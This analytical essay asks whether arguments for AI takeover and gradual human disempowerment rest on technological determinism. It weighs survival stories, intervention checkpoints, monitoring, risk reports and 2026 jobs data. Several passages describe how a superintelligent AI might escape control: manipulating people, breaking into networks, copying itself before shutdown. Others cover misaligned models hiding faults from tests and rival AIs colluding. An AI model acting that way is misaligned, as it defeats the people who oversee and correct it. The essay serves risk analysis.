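Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, found 14 arguments of this type from 12 speakers. It also found six arguments from four speakers who relied only on the gap in intelligence, reasoning that a much more intelligent system could predict and exploit people whatever its goals.

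The title doesn't claim that anyone will build superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop it, which would keep all powerful chips where inspectors can monitor them. They suggest a limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024 for anyone outside the scheme, and they want governments to be ready to enforce the treaty by force. Someone who held the autonomy claim would have no reason to propose this. They think that without a treaty, companies and governments will probably keep going because each is afraid of falling behind. That is Dafoe's mechanism of competition, so their development premise needs soft determinism at most.

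Their effect premise is much more deterministic. The word "anyone" means that it doesn't matter whether the builder is American or Chinese, careful or greedy. Once the machine exists, the same result follows whatever people want. This comes close to passing Bimber's test for nomological determinism, since the cause is an artefact and the earlier state fixes the later one. But the law covers only the step from one kind of machine to one outcome, and it doesn't make anyone build the machine. An engineer who says that a bridge will collapse under any lorry heavier than 40 tonnes is also stating something like a law, and the usual response is to ban heavier lorries from the bridge.

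The phrase "anything like present methods" limits the law further. If researchers learned to give an AI the aims they intended, the effect premise would no longer hold. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the most common reason for predicting catastrophe is that people are expected to build superintelligence before they solve this problem. On this view, the outcome depends on which of two research efforts finishes first, and the paper says that people put vast resources into making AI more powerful and far less into making it safe. Even the hardest premise therefore depends partly on what people decide to fund.

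A common step in the case for the law is that most possible aims leave no place for humans. This is weak by itself, because developers don't pick an aim at random. Most possible arrangements of steel don't fly either, but aircraft makers don't choose one at random. The argument therefore relies on the claim that training gives developers too little control over the result. This claim about present engineering may be right, but it's less certain than the book's title suggests.

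### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne reduce the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't cover a world in which AI governs but people still run their own lives.

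If humanity survives, one of the premises must be false. They describe four ways in which this could happen:

- In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research.
- In alignment, powerful systems have aims that give them no reason to destroy people.
- In oversight, some powerful systems do have such a reason, but people reliably detect and disable them.

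The first premise, that powerful AI is coming, is a forecast about what people will do, not a law of technological development, because a ban would make it false. The reasons given for thinking a ban difficult also concern people: governments don't agree that the danger is real, the rewards are tempting, and each developer bears only a small part of the risk it creates.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also think that accidents could overcome these obstacles, so preventing an accident could make a worse one more likely. Suppose a safety device stops an AI from destroying a small city. Nobody is shocked, research continues, and a later system gets past the device and destroys humanity. If the city had been lost, governments might have banned the research in time. None of the three concludes that people should let accidents happen, but they want safety researchers to think about how to turn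 an accident, or a near miss, into a ban. This idea assumes that public opinion can redirect a whole technology.

The alignment story doesn't require AI to be good. A system that cared only about obscure mathematics might leave people alone. Proponents of the takeover argument offer several reasons to doubt that this would save anyone. Mathematics takes computers and electricity, which people also want. A system that is indifferent to people may still resist their attempts to control it. And if a lab did build an AI that flew off into space, the lab would go back to work on one that it could use. This last reason depends on market selection, so it would weaken if customers or regulators wanted something else.

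The closest thing to hard determinism in the paper is its case against oversight. Small risks add up over long periods. If the chance of destruction is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of surviving T years is

(1 − p)^T.

A risk of 0.1 per cent a year leaves a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years. For a 99 per cent chance, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 100,000. Both calculations assume that the yearly risk stays the same. If it started at 0.1 per cent and halved every ten years, the total risk over all future time would be only about 1.5 per cent.

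The argument for an AI takeover depends on whether safety can keep improving. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt it, because they expect researchers with a safe system to give up some of that safety for more power, a temptation they think could be overwhelming in the long run. This is close to normative determinism, with power in place of efficiency, and they apply it to thousands of years of human behaviour. People haven't always behaved like this. Airliners have hardly become faster since the 1960s, while fatal accidents per flight have fallen enormously, so the industry kept most of its gains in safety instead of trading them for speed. AI developers may be less patient than airlines, but that doesn't make it inevitable that they will trade safety for power.

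To estimate the overall risk, they multiply the chances that each survival story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They work through several imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
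| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The first four columns give the chance that each story succeeds. The "cultural plateau fan" has more faith in a ban than the "alignment fan", but estimates more than twice the risk. Someone can believe that people are able to stop a technology and still expect a disaster, because people may not stop it and little else would prevent the disaster.

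### The checkpoints

A natural objection is that people could prevent a takeover because they would have many chances to stop it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. People could decline to build a superintelligence. If they did build one, they could keep control of the resources it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons of mass destruction, and switch it off if it became a threat.

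Swoboda and colleagues think that every checkpoint after the superintelligence exists is weak, because such a system could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks instead of waiting for access, and copy itself to other computers before anyone could switch it off. If they are right, the number of checkpoints is a poor guide to the risk. Five independent checkpoints that each fail half the time would all fail about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). If the last four fail whenever the first does, the chance that all five fail is 50 per cent.

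The response premise of the takeover argument also depends on this reply, which has a gap. Bostrom defines superintelligence by cognitive performance, but the reply is about power, and a brilliant prisoner may still be unable to leave the cell. Swoboda and colleagues describe several plausible ways of turning intelligence into power, but they don't rule out that some precaution could block them all. To claim that no precaution could would be hard determinism about everything that happens after the machine exists.

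Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before construction more promising. They quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, a critic of AI doom, who says that people who fear a "Doomsday Computer" should not build one. Yudkowsky and Soares give the same advice but disagree with Pinker about how easy it is to follow. Swoboda and colleagues warn that developers may not recognise a dangerous system before they have built it, and that rivals may not agree to stop. As evidence, they note that no leading lab joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. OpenAI's halts in 2026 are encouraging because they show that a single company will sometimes stop for a few weeks, but they are far from an agreement among all the companies.

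### An agent is not an autonomous technology

The remaining complaint is that the takeover argument treats AI as an agent. Technological determinists have rarely thought that machines have aims. Heilbroner's steam mill changed working life without having any, and nobody steers the technological drift Winner describes. In the takeover argument, by contrast, one kind of artefact has aims and abilities. Whether the argument is right about AI therefore doesn't depend on whether people control technology in general.

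A government that gives a general command of the army runs some risk of a coup. A warning about that risk depends on the general's ambitions and on who could stop a coup, so it doesn't require determinism about armies. The takeover argument is a warning of this kind. It is fair to ask whether a trained network can have ambitions in the relevant sense, but studying the history of bicycles and stirrups can't settle that question.

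The warning is even compatible with social shaping. In a passage that Oldenburg and Papyshev quote, MIRI says that goal-oriented behaviour is economically useful and that the leading companies are trying to produce it. On that account, AI will have aims because companies want to sell systems that can pursue a task for days without help. One could go further and say that any takeover would be the fault of the people who built the system. Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar argument, that AI is dangerous only in combination with human frailty. They answer that if every harm from technology is attributed to human frailty, the claim becomes trivially true and does not help anyone decide what to do.

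AI agency would support the autonomy claim if AI systems came to design their successors with little help from people. But the claim would then be true only of AI, only from then on, and only because people had handed over the work. A successful takeover would have a similar effect, since human choices would then make little difference to anything. Van de Poel is therefore right to find the idea of autonomous technology in the popular fear of AI. But in the takeover argument, the disaster people are trying to avoid is a world where something like hard determinism is true, and they can try to avoid it only if it isn't true yet.

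### Capability, power and control

If the two sides don't differ over determinism, they differ, on Narayanan and Kapoor's account, over which step toward a loss of human control to prevent. In the chain they describe, growing capability gives AI systems power, and power leads to the loss of control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They say people who fear superintelligence have given up on keeping capable systems from gaining power and hope to make powerful systems harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep capable systems from gaining power by limiting what they can reach, using audits, monitoring, automatic cut-outs and the security rule that each program gets only the access it needs.

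They also expect organisations to be cautious. A robot told to fetch paperclips might take the order too literally and steal them, but its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. They point out that hospitals and courts still mostly make predictions with simple statistical methods that are decades old. A more complex tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis missed two thirds of the cases.

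*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes six claims. The most important for this argument concern adoption and control. On adoption, it argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having chosen to adopt it. It also cites the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in 2025. Its owners briefly took it down, and millions of people went on asking it for facts after it returned.

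The Grok case is good evidence that a company will release a badly tested system, but weaker evidence that anyone would give such a system control of a power grid. The self-driving car company Cruise is evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's side, since it took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. The two sides are partly talking about different users. The AI Futures Project cares most about AI labs, governments and armed forces, and an army has no licence for a regulator to take away. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a serious omission if rivalry between states drives the danger.

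On control, the AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and restricted access are useful while AI is roughly as capable as people, but thinks they will fail after that. Good passwords are enough against ordinary criminals but not against a determined foreign intelligence service. An agency facing such an enemy also has to make sure its own staff aren't working for the other side, which for AI means alignment. The comparison is apt if AI becomes that capable, but whether it will is a large part of the two sides' disagreement.

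The reply needs only a soft determinism, because its claim about adoption is another version of selection by competition. *AI 2027* also has more than one ending. In one, mediocre controls keep people alive long enough to muddle through, so the forecasters evidently think that choices matter.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in a guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that even AI that improves itself won't become superintelligent, because the main limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, in the organisations and laws that determine what it may do, and a better design can't remove them. They even say that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem "particularly hard". But they also stress that human choices could produce radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*, and they describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction.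 This concedes more than it may seem to, because if human choices could lead to a takeover, somebody who warns of one isn't making a determinist mistake.

In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan defend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm instead of restricting who can have powerful AI. They are replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government measures. Their best example is software that finds security flaws. These tools have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone, including criminals, can use them for free. Yet they have helped defenders more, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend similar investment in protecting hospitals, schools and power grids, and in screening orders for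 synthetic DNA.

This argument is persuasive about misuse, where an attacker and a defender have similar tools and each tool does what its owner wants. In a takeover, the defender's tool may not do what the defender wants. In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China rely on misaligned AIs to protect them from each other, and the two AIs make a deal. Well-protected power grids would still help, since they slow down any attacker. But resilience can replace alignment only if people have an AI they can trust or can manage the defence without AI.

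On development, the critics of determinism sound more like determinists than Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that governments could stop the technology. Kapoor and Narayanan think that governments mostly can't. They argue that restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, and that these capabilities will "inevitably become widely available", because the techniques are well known and rival states can catch up within months. Since these reasons are practical, this is soft determinism, like the other side's view of competition.

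### Evidence about the effect premise

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. By contrast, they think more observation wouldn't help much in assessing the risk of nuclear war. The AI Futures Project rejects this distinction because forecasts of nuclear war also depend on facts that somebody could discover, such as what a particular leader is planning. It adds that in early 2020 many people thought a pandemic too speculative to prepare for.

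The AI Futures Project is right that uncertainty is no reason to act as if the risk were zero. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that evidence bears on the question. Testing models can provide evidence for or against the effect premise, so the premise is not a dogma about technology, and this weakens the charge of determinism.

People do test them. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic assessed the risk that its own models would take harmful actions on their own initiative and contribute to a catastrophe, and found it "very low, but not fully negligible" (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). By its August 2026 report, which described the position in mid-July, the company had raised its rating from "very low" to "low".

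METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviews such reports. For an earlier review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used the company's published test results, outside research, its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete, and unpublished material from Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

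METR's objection there was about automated research, not misalignment, but it shows that outsiders can examine the evidence for a company's rating and find it insufficient. They would have nothing to examine if the argument for a takeover relied on a law of history.

Anthropic's low rating is somewhat reassuring about the models of mid-2026, but less so about later ones. A model may pose little risk because its aims are harmless, or only because it isn't capable enough to do much damage. In the second case, making it more capable removes the reason to think it's safe.

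How far a clean test result should reassure anyone depends on how good the test is, as a small illustrative calculation shows. Suppose that before any tests there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, that a test catches such a model with probability s, and that it never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

0.2(1 − s) / (0.2(1 − s) + 0.8).

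A clean result from a test with s = 0.9 reduces the chance to about 2 per cent, but with s = 0.3 it is still about 15 per cent. A clean result from a weak test therefore changes the estimate very little, and a model that can hide its faults makes every test weaker.

The evidence is also limited because Yudkowsky and Soares make their claim about superintelligence, and all the tests so far are on systems that fall short of it. Researchers can compare successive generations of models to study how well a method that works on today's models will work on much more capable ones, but they can't settle the question completely in advance. The effect premise is therefore empirical in roughly the way that a claim about an untested aircraft is. Engineers can learn a lot from scale models in a wind tunnel, but they can't fully confirm the claim until someone flies the aircraft.

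### The same number from opposite views

Two people with opposite views about determinism can reach the same estimate of the risk. In the following example, which uses illustrative numbers, both multiply the development, effect and response factors. One thinks that choices don't matter and therefore needs only one set of factors. The other thinks that everything depends on whether the leading countries race or hold back.

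| | AI gets built | It fails harmfully | Nobody corrects it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices do not matter | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 18% |
| Choices matter: race | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 38% |
| Choices matter: restraint | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.5% |

The person who thinks that choices matter doesn't know which course governments will take, and puts the chance of a race at 45 per cent. The overall estimate is then

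0.45 × 0.38 + 0.55 × 0.015 ≈ 0.18.

Both people say 18 per cent, so you can't tell from the figure which of them is the determinist. But if diplomacy could cut the chance of a race from 45 to 25 per cent, the second person's estimate would fall to about 11 per cent while the determinist's stayed at 18, so only the second person would recommend diplomacy as a way to reduce the risk.

To tell whether somebody is a determinist, one has to ask them for the risk under each policy separately. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say in a footnote that these separate estimates may be more relevant for choosing a safety strategy. The gap between the two estimates measures how much the person thinks the choice of policy matters. It is 36.5 percentage points for the second person in the example and zero for the determinist.

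Suppose somebody accepts nearly everything in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and thinks that, whatever policy governments adopt, there is a 95 per cent chance that a superintelligence would fail harmfully and a 95 per cent chance that nobody would correct it. A race makes construction 95 per cent likely, and a strictly enforced halt makes it 5 per cent likely. The risk is then about 86 per cent with a race and 4.5 per cent with a halt. This is by far the gloomiest view of a race, and policy changes only one of its three factors, but the gap of about 81 points is more than twice as wide as the one in the table.

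## Which form does the argument for a gradual loss of human control need?

People could lose control even if no AI system tries to seize power, by handing over one job after another to machines that do it better or more cheaply. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and perhaps in extinction, even if AI improves only in small steps and every system does what its owner asks.

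In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that such scenarios are still technologically determinist, because they show a society sliding towards disaster with no real opposition. This objection is more serious here than against the takeover argument, because gradual disempowerment is a claim about how companies, governments and the public behave, which historians know a lot about.

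### Why institutions serve people now

People steer the economy, culture and the state partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also steer these systems without trying, because none of them can run without human work. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underestimate, since nobody has seen a society without it.

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and payment for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. A shopper can buy coffee because growers, shippers and baristas want the shopper's money, and the shopper has money because somebody wants their work. If AI did the work, wages would disappear, and firms would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. This could happen without any company intending it, because a firm that kept people checking every decision would lose business to one that didn't.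 Students and employers would also stop investing in skills that they expected AI to acquire, which would make replacing people even more attractive.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food, land or energy. Relative disempowerment could look like an economic boom. If people's incomes grow by 2 per cent a year while the whole economy grows by 10 per cent, after 30 years people are about 80 per cent richer, but their share of the economy has fallen to about a tenth of what it was ((1.02/1.10)³⁰ ≈ 0.10).

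In the argument's account of culture, ideas and customs compete for human attention. Until now, ideas have needed people to hold and spread them, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. AI systems can write, recommend and absorb ideas themselves, which would remove that limit. An early example, which did little harm, is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. This cultural pattern survives partly because machines reproduce it easily.

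Finally, governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need pushed states to become more representative. It also restrains dictators, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that funded itself by taxing AI companies and policed the streets with machines would be like the oil states in Keller's argument, except that it wouldn't need human soldiers either.

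### How the losses reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these systems would correct one another for long, because one system can influence another harmfully as easily as helpfully. Voters could make the state tax AI and support everyone who lost a job, but companies can also use their profits to sway governments and public attitudes. Tobacco companies did this for decades, and AI companies would have similar reasons to do so and possibly much more money.

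A remedy for one problem can also make another worse. If the state pays everyone an income from taxes on AI, nobody starves, but people come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control over the state would help with both problems, but would also make the state more vulnerable to any influence AI had had on voters' opinions.

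People might keep their influence by owning the AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite researcher Beren Millidge's counterexample of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The decline took a long time, though, and many landowners stayed rich, so the example is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

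### An accumulation of crises

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes from "accumulative" ones. A decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, has one overwhelming cause. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock that it could once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

The illustration is a scenario set in 2040 called MISTER, an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments have tried a basic income, but political constraints and companies' resistance to taxes have kept it inadequate. Fake video and targeted propaganda have made it hard to agree on facts. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on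 three continents. Markets crash, riots break out and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Governments are too distrusted and too busy with domestic problems to respond together.

In both scenarios, damage in one part of society weakens the others. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario requires no malicious actor, but Kasirzadeh's depends on a deliberate attack, so part of it is ordinary misuse of AI in a society that can no longer cope with it.

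### Jedlička's critique

Jedlička credits both scenarios with bringing economics, politics and culture into a debate that had been mostly about machines, but thinks they use the social sciences only superficially. Jedlička's main complaint is that the feedback in both scenarios is "exclusively" reinforcing, meaning that it enlarges a change, as when job losses weaken unions and weaker unions make further job losses easier. Jedlička finds no correcting feedback, which works against a change, as when job losses provoke a strike that stops them.

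The scenarios also extrapolate present trends and assume that people's attitudes won't change. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues derive the risk from "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives". Both scenarios leave out organised resistance, which reduces people to onlookers. Jedlička blames this partly on systems theory, which is useful for tracing how one sector affects another but has long been weak on conflict. A related complaint is that the scenarios assume AI will spread in much the same way everywhere.

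To repair this, Jedlička proposes adding several social mechanisms, by which the paper means recurrent processes that change how a technology spreads and what it does:

- Interpretation: people react to what they believe AI is doing. If the public blames AI for lay-offs, it hardly matters politically that bad management caused them.
- Mobilisation and countermobilisation: people who lose work or autonomy may organise against AI, and people whose living depends on it may organise to defend it. Jedlička calls the two camps "anti-AI radicals" and "AI-loyalists".
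- Path dependence and lock-in: early decisions become expensive to reverse. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a fight between railway companies over the width of the track, and choices about whether to release AI models openly could have similarly lasting effects.
- Divergence between political systems: the European Union's labour protections, the Chinese Communist Party's grip on the economy and America's lighter rules will make AI spread at different speeds.
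- Attachment and reactance: some people will grow fond of AI companions, while others will feel that AI threatens their freedom and fight to restore it, which psychologists call reactance. Jedlička cites a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't even speak.

Together these mechanisms could produce what Jedlička calls a "social singularity". Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a threshold, such as an intelligence explosion, after which everything changes. Jedlička argues that the upheaval may come before the threshold. If enough people expect superintelligent AI, they may act on that expectation forcefully enough to change how companies develop it or governments regulate it. The term covers only reactions strong enough to change the course of the technology, so ordinary protest or a slow regulator wouldn't count. The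 reaction might prevent the technological singularity, or people might ignore the warnings and reach it anyway.

### Resistance that happens and fails

Jedlička's "exclusively" is too strong. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative path as a zigzag, with dips that stand for local recoveries. In her account of politics, citizens resist surveillance, and governments respond with more of it. She also calls for research into early signs that correcting feedback "can no longer contain an escalating process", which implies that she thinks such feedback exists at first.

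Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect opposition. They write that those who resist the pressure to replace people "will eventually be displaced by those who do not", that unions will lose leverage, and that a state with advanced AI might be able to predict unrest and shut it down. They expect laws requiring human oversight and taxes on AI revenue to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies will look for ways round them and countries without them may grow faster. They claim that resistance may well occur and fail, and refuting this takes different evidence from refuting a claim that no one will resist. Jedlička partly concedes this, noting that they mention revolution but assume that an AI-equipped security force will hold it off.

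Pointing to past revolts is therefore not enough, because what matters is whether they worked. Jedlička's examples are the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. Parliament made breaking the machines a capital offence, and the government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites. The Swing rioters had more success. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines didn't return on the old scale. More recently, American screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI.

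The screenwriters' success fits Kulveit and colleagues' theory quite well, because the studios couldn't make new shows without them. A small model shows how the same resistance could work early and fail late. Let x be the share of society's work that AI does. Suppose that the incentive to replace people raises x by 3 percentage points a year, and that resistance lowers it by 5(1 − x) points, since people can withhold only the work they still do. The yearly change in points is then

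3 − 5(1 − x).

AI's share of the work falls by 1 point a year when it is at 20 per cent, but rises by half a point a year, and then faster, when it is at 50 per cent. The turning point is 40 per cent, which society could pass if people organised too late or AI improved suddenly. If better AI strengthens the incentive from 3 points to 4, the turning point drops to 20 per cent. At 5 points or more, resistance can't reduce AI's share, whatever its level.

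People can lose control in this model even though corrective feedback operates throughout. A hard determinist would also have to claim that no law, tax or treaty could keep the incentive below 5, which Kulveit and colleagues don't claim. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, but they say it is currently possible to intervene.

Jedlička does find a real gap, however. Automated police might explain why a revolt would fail once the state no longer needs people, but not why voters, unions and courts would fail in the years before, when their leverage is still high. To explain that earlier failure, Kulveit and colleagues rely on competition and the difficulty of noticing a slow change, and they say little about who would organise, when, or with what allies. A scenario with named groups and their interests would be much easier to test.

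Jedlička's mechanisms don't all help prevent disempowerment either. Lock-in makes mistakes harder to undo, and attachment creates voters who will defend AI. Differences between countries help only if the cautious ones can stay cautious. By making the future more varied, the mechanisms lower the chance of a smooth decline more than the chance of disempowerment. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an even chance of a serious revolt, that a revolt prevents disempowerment three times in ten, and that nothing else does. The probability of the smooth path is then 50 per cent, but the probability of disempowerment is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 85 per cent.

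Jedlička makes concessions to determinism that allow for this. Jedlička accepts that determinist scenarios are useful for finding physical limits, and grants that some paths may end in the disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe. Events could also follow their scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt, and a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order. Societies have often corrected their mistakes with technology, but Jedlička warns against survivorship bias, the error of judging the odds only from cases that turned out well, and sees no guarantee that societies will be as lucky with AI that is cleverer than people.

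### What each step assumes

The argument requires incentives that reward replacing people and a response too weak to offset them, but it does not require technology to develop by a logic of its own.

| Step | What it assumes | Form |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes able to do most human work | Rivalry and profit keep developers improving it | Soft |
| Institutions replace people with AI | Those that refuse fall behind | Soft |
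| Institutions then serve people less | They were responsive mainly because they needed people | Soft, but close to hard |
| Nobody chooses the overall result | Each decision looks sensible to whoever makes it | Unintended-consequence |
| People fail to correct it in time | Their leverage falls faster than they can organise | Soft |
| The loss becomes permanent | Nothing people do afterwards makes much difference | Hard |

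The soft steps depend mostly on Dafoe's mechanism of competition, and Kulveit and colleagues cite him for it. They also cite a 2024 article by MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". This claim applies only under competitive conditions, which governments can sometimes change by agreement, so it is not hard determinism despite its wording.

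The argument's boldest claim about society is that institutions would stop serving people. Norway is some evidence against it. The country has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and remains a democracy, so a government whose income doesn't come from its citizens' work won't necessarily neglect them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its people to teach, nurse, build and defend the country. There is no known case of a state that needed nothing from its citizens, so the claim can't be tested directly against history.

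*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the work of many agents, which resembles Winner's technological drift. The resemblance is only partial, because someone has already foreseen this effect and published a warning. Even if every chief executive read the paper and believed it, most would still have a reason to automate before their rivals did. Competition would therefore have to explain why the process continues after the warnings, though ignorance may explain why it starts.

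The hard step at the end describes the catastrophe itself, as it does in the takeover argument.

### Jobs and regulators in 2026

If AI is starting to displace people, the effect should appear early in payroll data. The American evidence is mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from the payroll company ADP up to June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11 per cent since November 2022, while employment in less exposed occupations had grown by about 10 per cent. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with a gap of 15 per cent a year earlier.

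Employers seem to have done this mostly by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The declines were concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mostly assists workers, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced staff. Since today's beginners are the only source of experienced workers in 2040, this is roughly what one would expect if firms had begun to stop investing in human skill.

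Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI causes the gap. It remains when they leave out technology firms and adjust for higher interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in their data than in national surveys.

By contrast, CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports a Statistics Canada study that found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased the rate at which people left jobs. Between the six months before November 2022 and the six months before August 2026, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 per cent in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 per cent in jobs where AI could more easily replace them. The hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5 to 1.9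 per cent, but it had been above 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have been correcting for heavy hiring during the pandemic. However, the Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations increasingly struggle to find work.

These results may all be correct, since they cover different countries, age groups and measures. They are useful evidence about 2026, but very weak evidence about the effects of AI that could do nearly every job. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks and collapse only shortly before it can do them all. Employment could therefore be healthy now even if people are disempowered later, and a bad market for young programmers could be part of an ordinary industrial change that ends with people in other work. Job figures also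 leave out much of what the argument is about. Kulveit and colleagues would rather track AI's share of GDP, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow.

European regulators have provided some evidence of correcting feedback. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that in August 2026 the European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the EU's AI law. The requests came after hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had prompted calls for tougher safeguards.

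This counts against any scenario in which institutions only watch, and it supports Jedlička's expectation that political systems will respond differently. It is weaker evidence that they would stop a gradual loss of human influence. A request for information doesn't by itself make a company change anything. Hacking is also a visible incident with identifiable victims, whereas a company that lets AI make more of its decisions each year may never cause an incident or break a law. The Commission has power over foreign AI companies largely because they want to sell to some 450 million Europeans with money to spend, and much more capable AI could make companies less dependent on such customers.

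## Does believing that AI is inevitable help to make it so?

If regulators, lawmakers, voters and engineers all believe that AI will advance whatever they do, they may never try to steer it, and its progress will then seem to confirm their belief. The normative account of determinism addresses this possibility by attributing technology's apparent independence to people's values, which could change.

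### When efficiency outranks everything else

Bimber takes the normative account mainly from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. When people choose between two designs, they can ask which is cheaper or faster, but also which is fairer, safer or better to live with. If they ask only about cost and speed, the most efficient design always wins, without anyone seeming to have chosen it. Ellul wrote that the engineer in such a society only records results, because measuring two methods already settles the choice between them. In a 1968 essay, Habermas extended the argument to politics. When prosperity seems to depend on technical progress, governments start to treat questions about how people want to live as technical problems for experts, which leaves voters little to decide.

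Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, treats technological determinism as a set of assumptions that shape politics without anyone having to defend them. One of them is that if people can build something, they ought to. This is clearly wrong as a description of what people do, since many promising inventions have come to nothing. But citizens who accept it will think the government's job is to help them adapt to new technology, and they won't ask it to choose between technologies.

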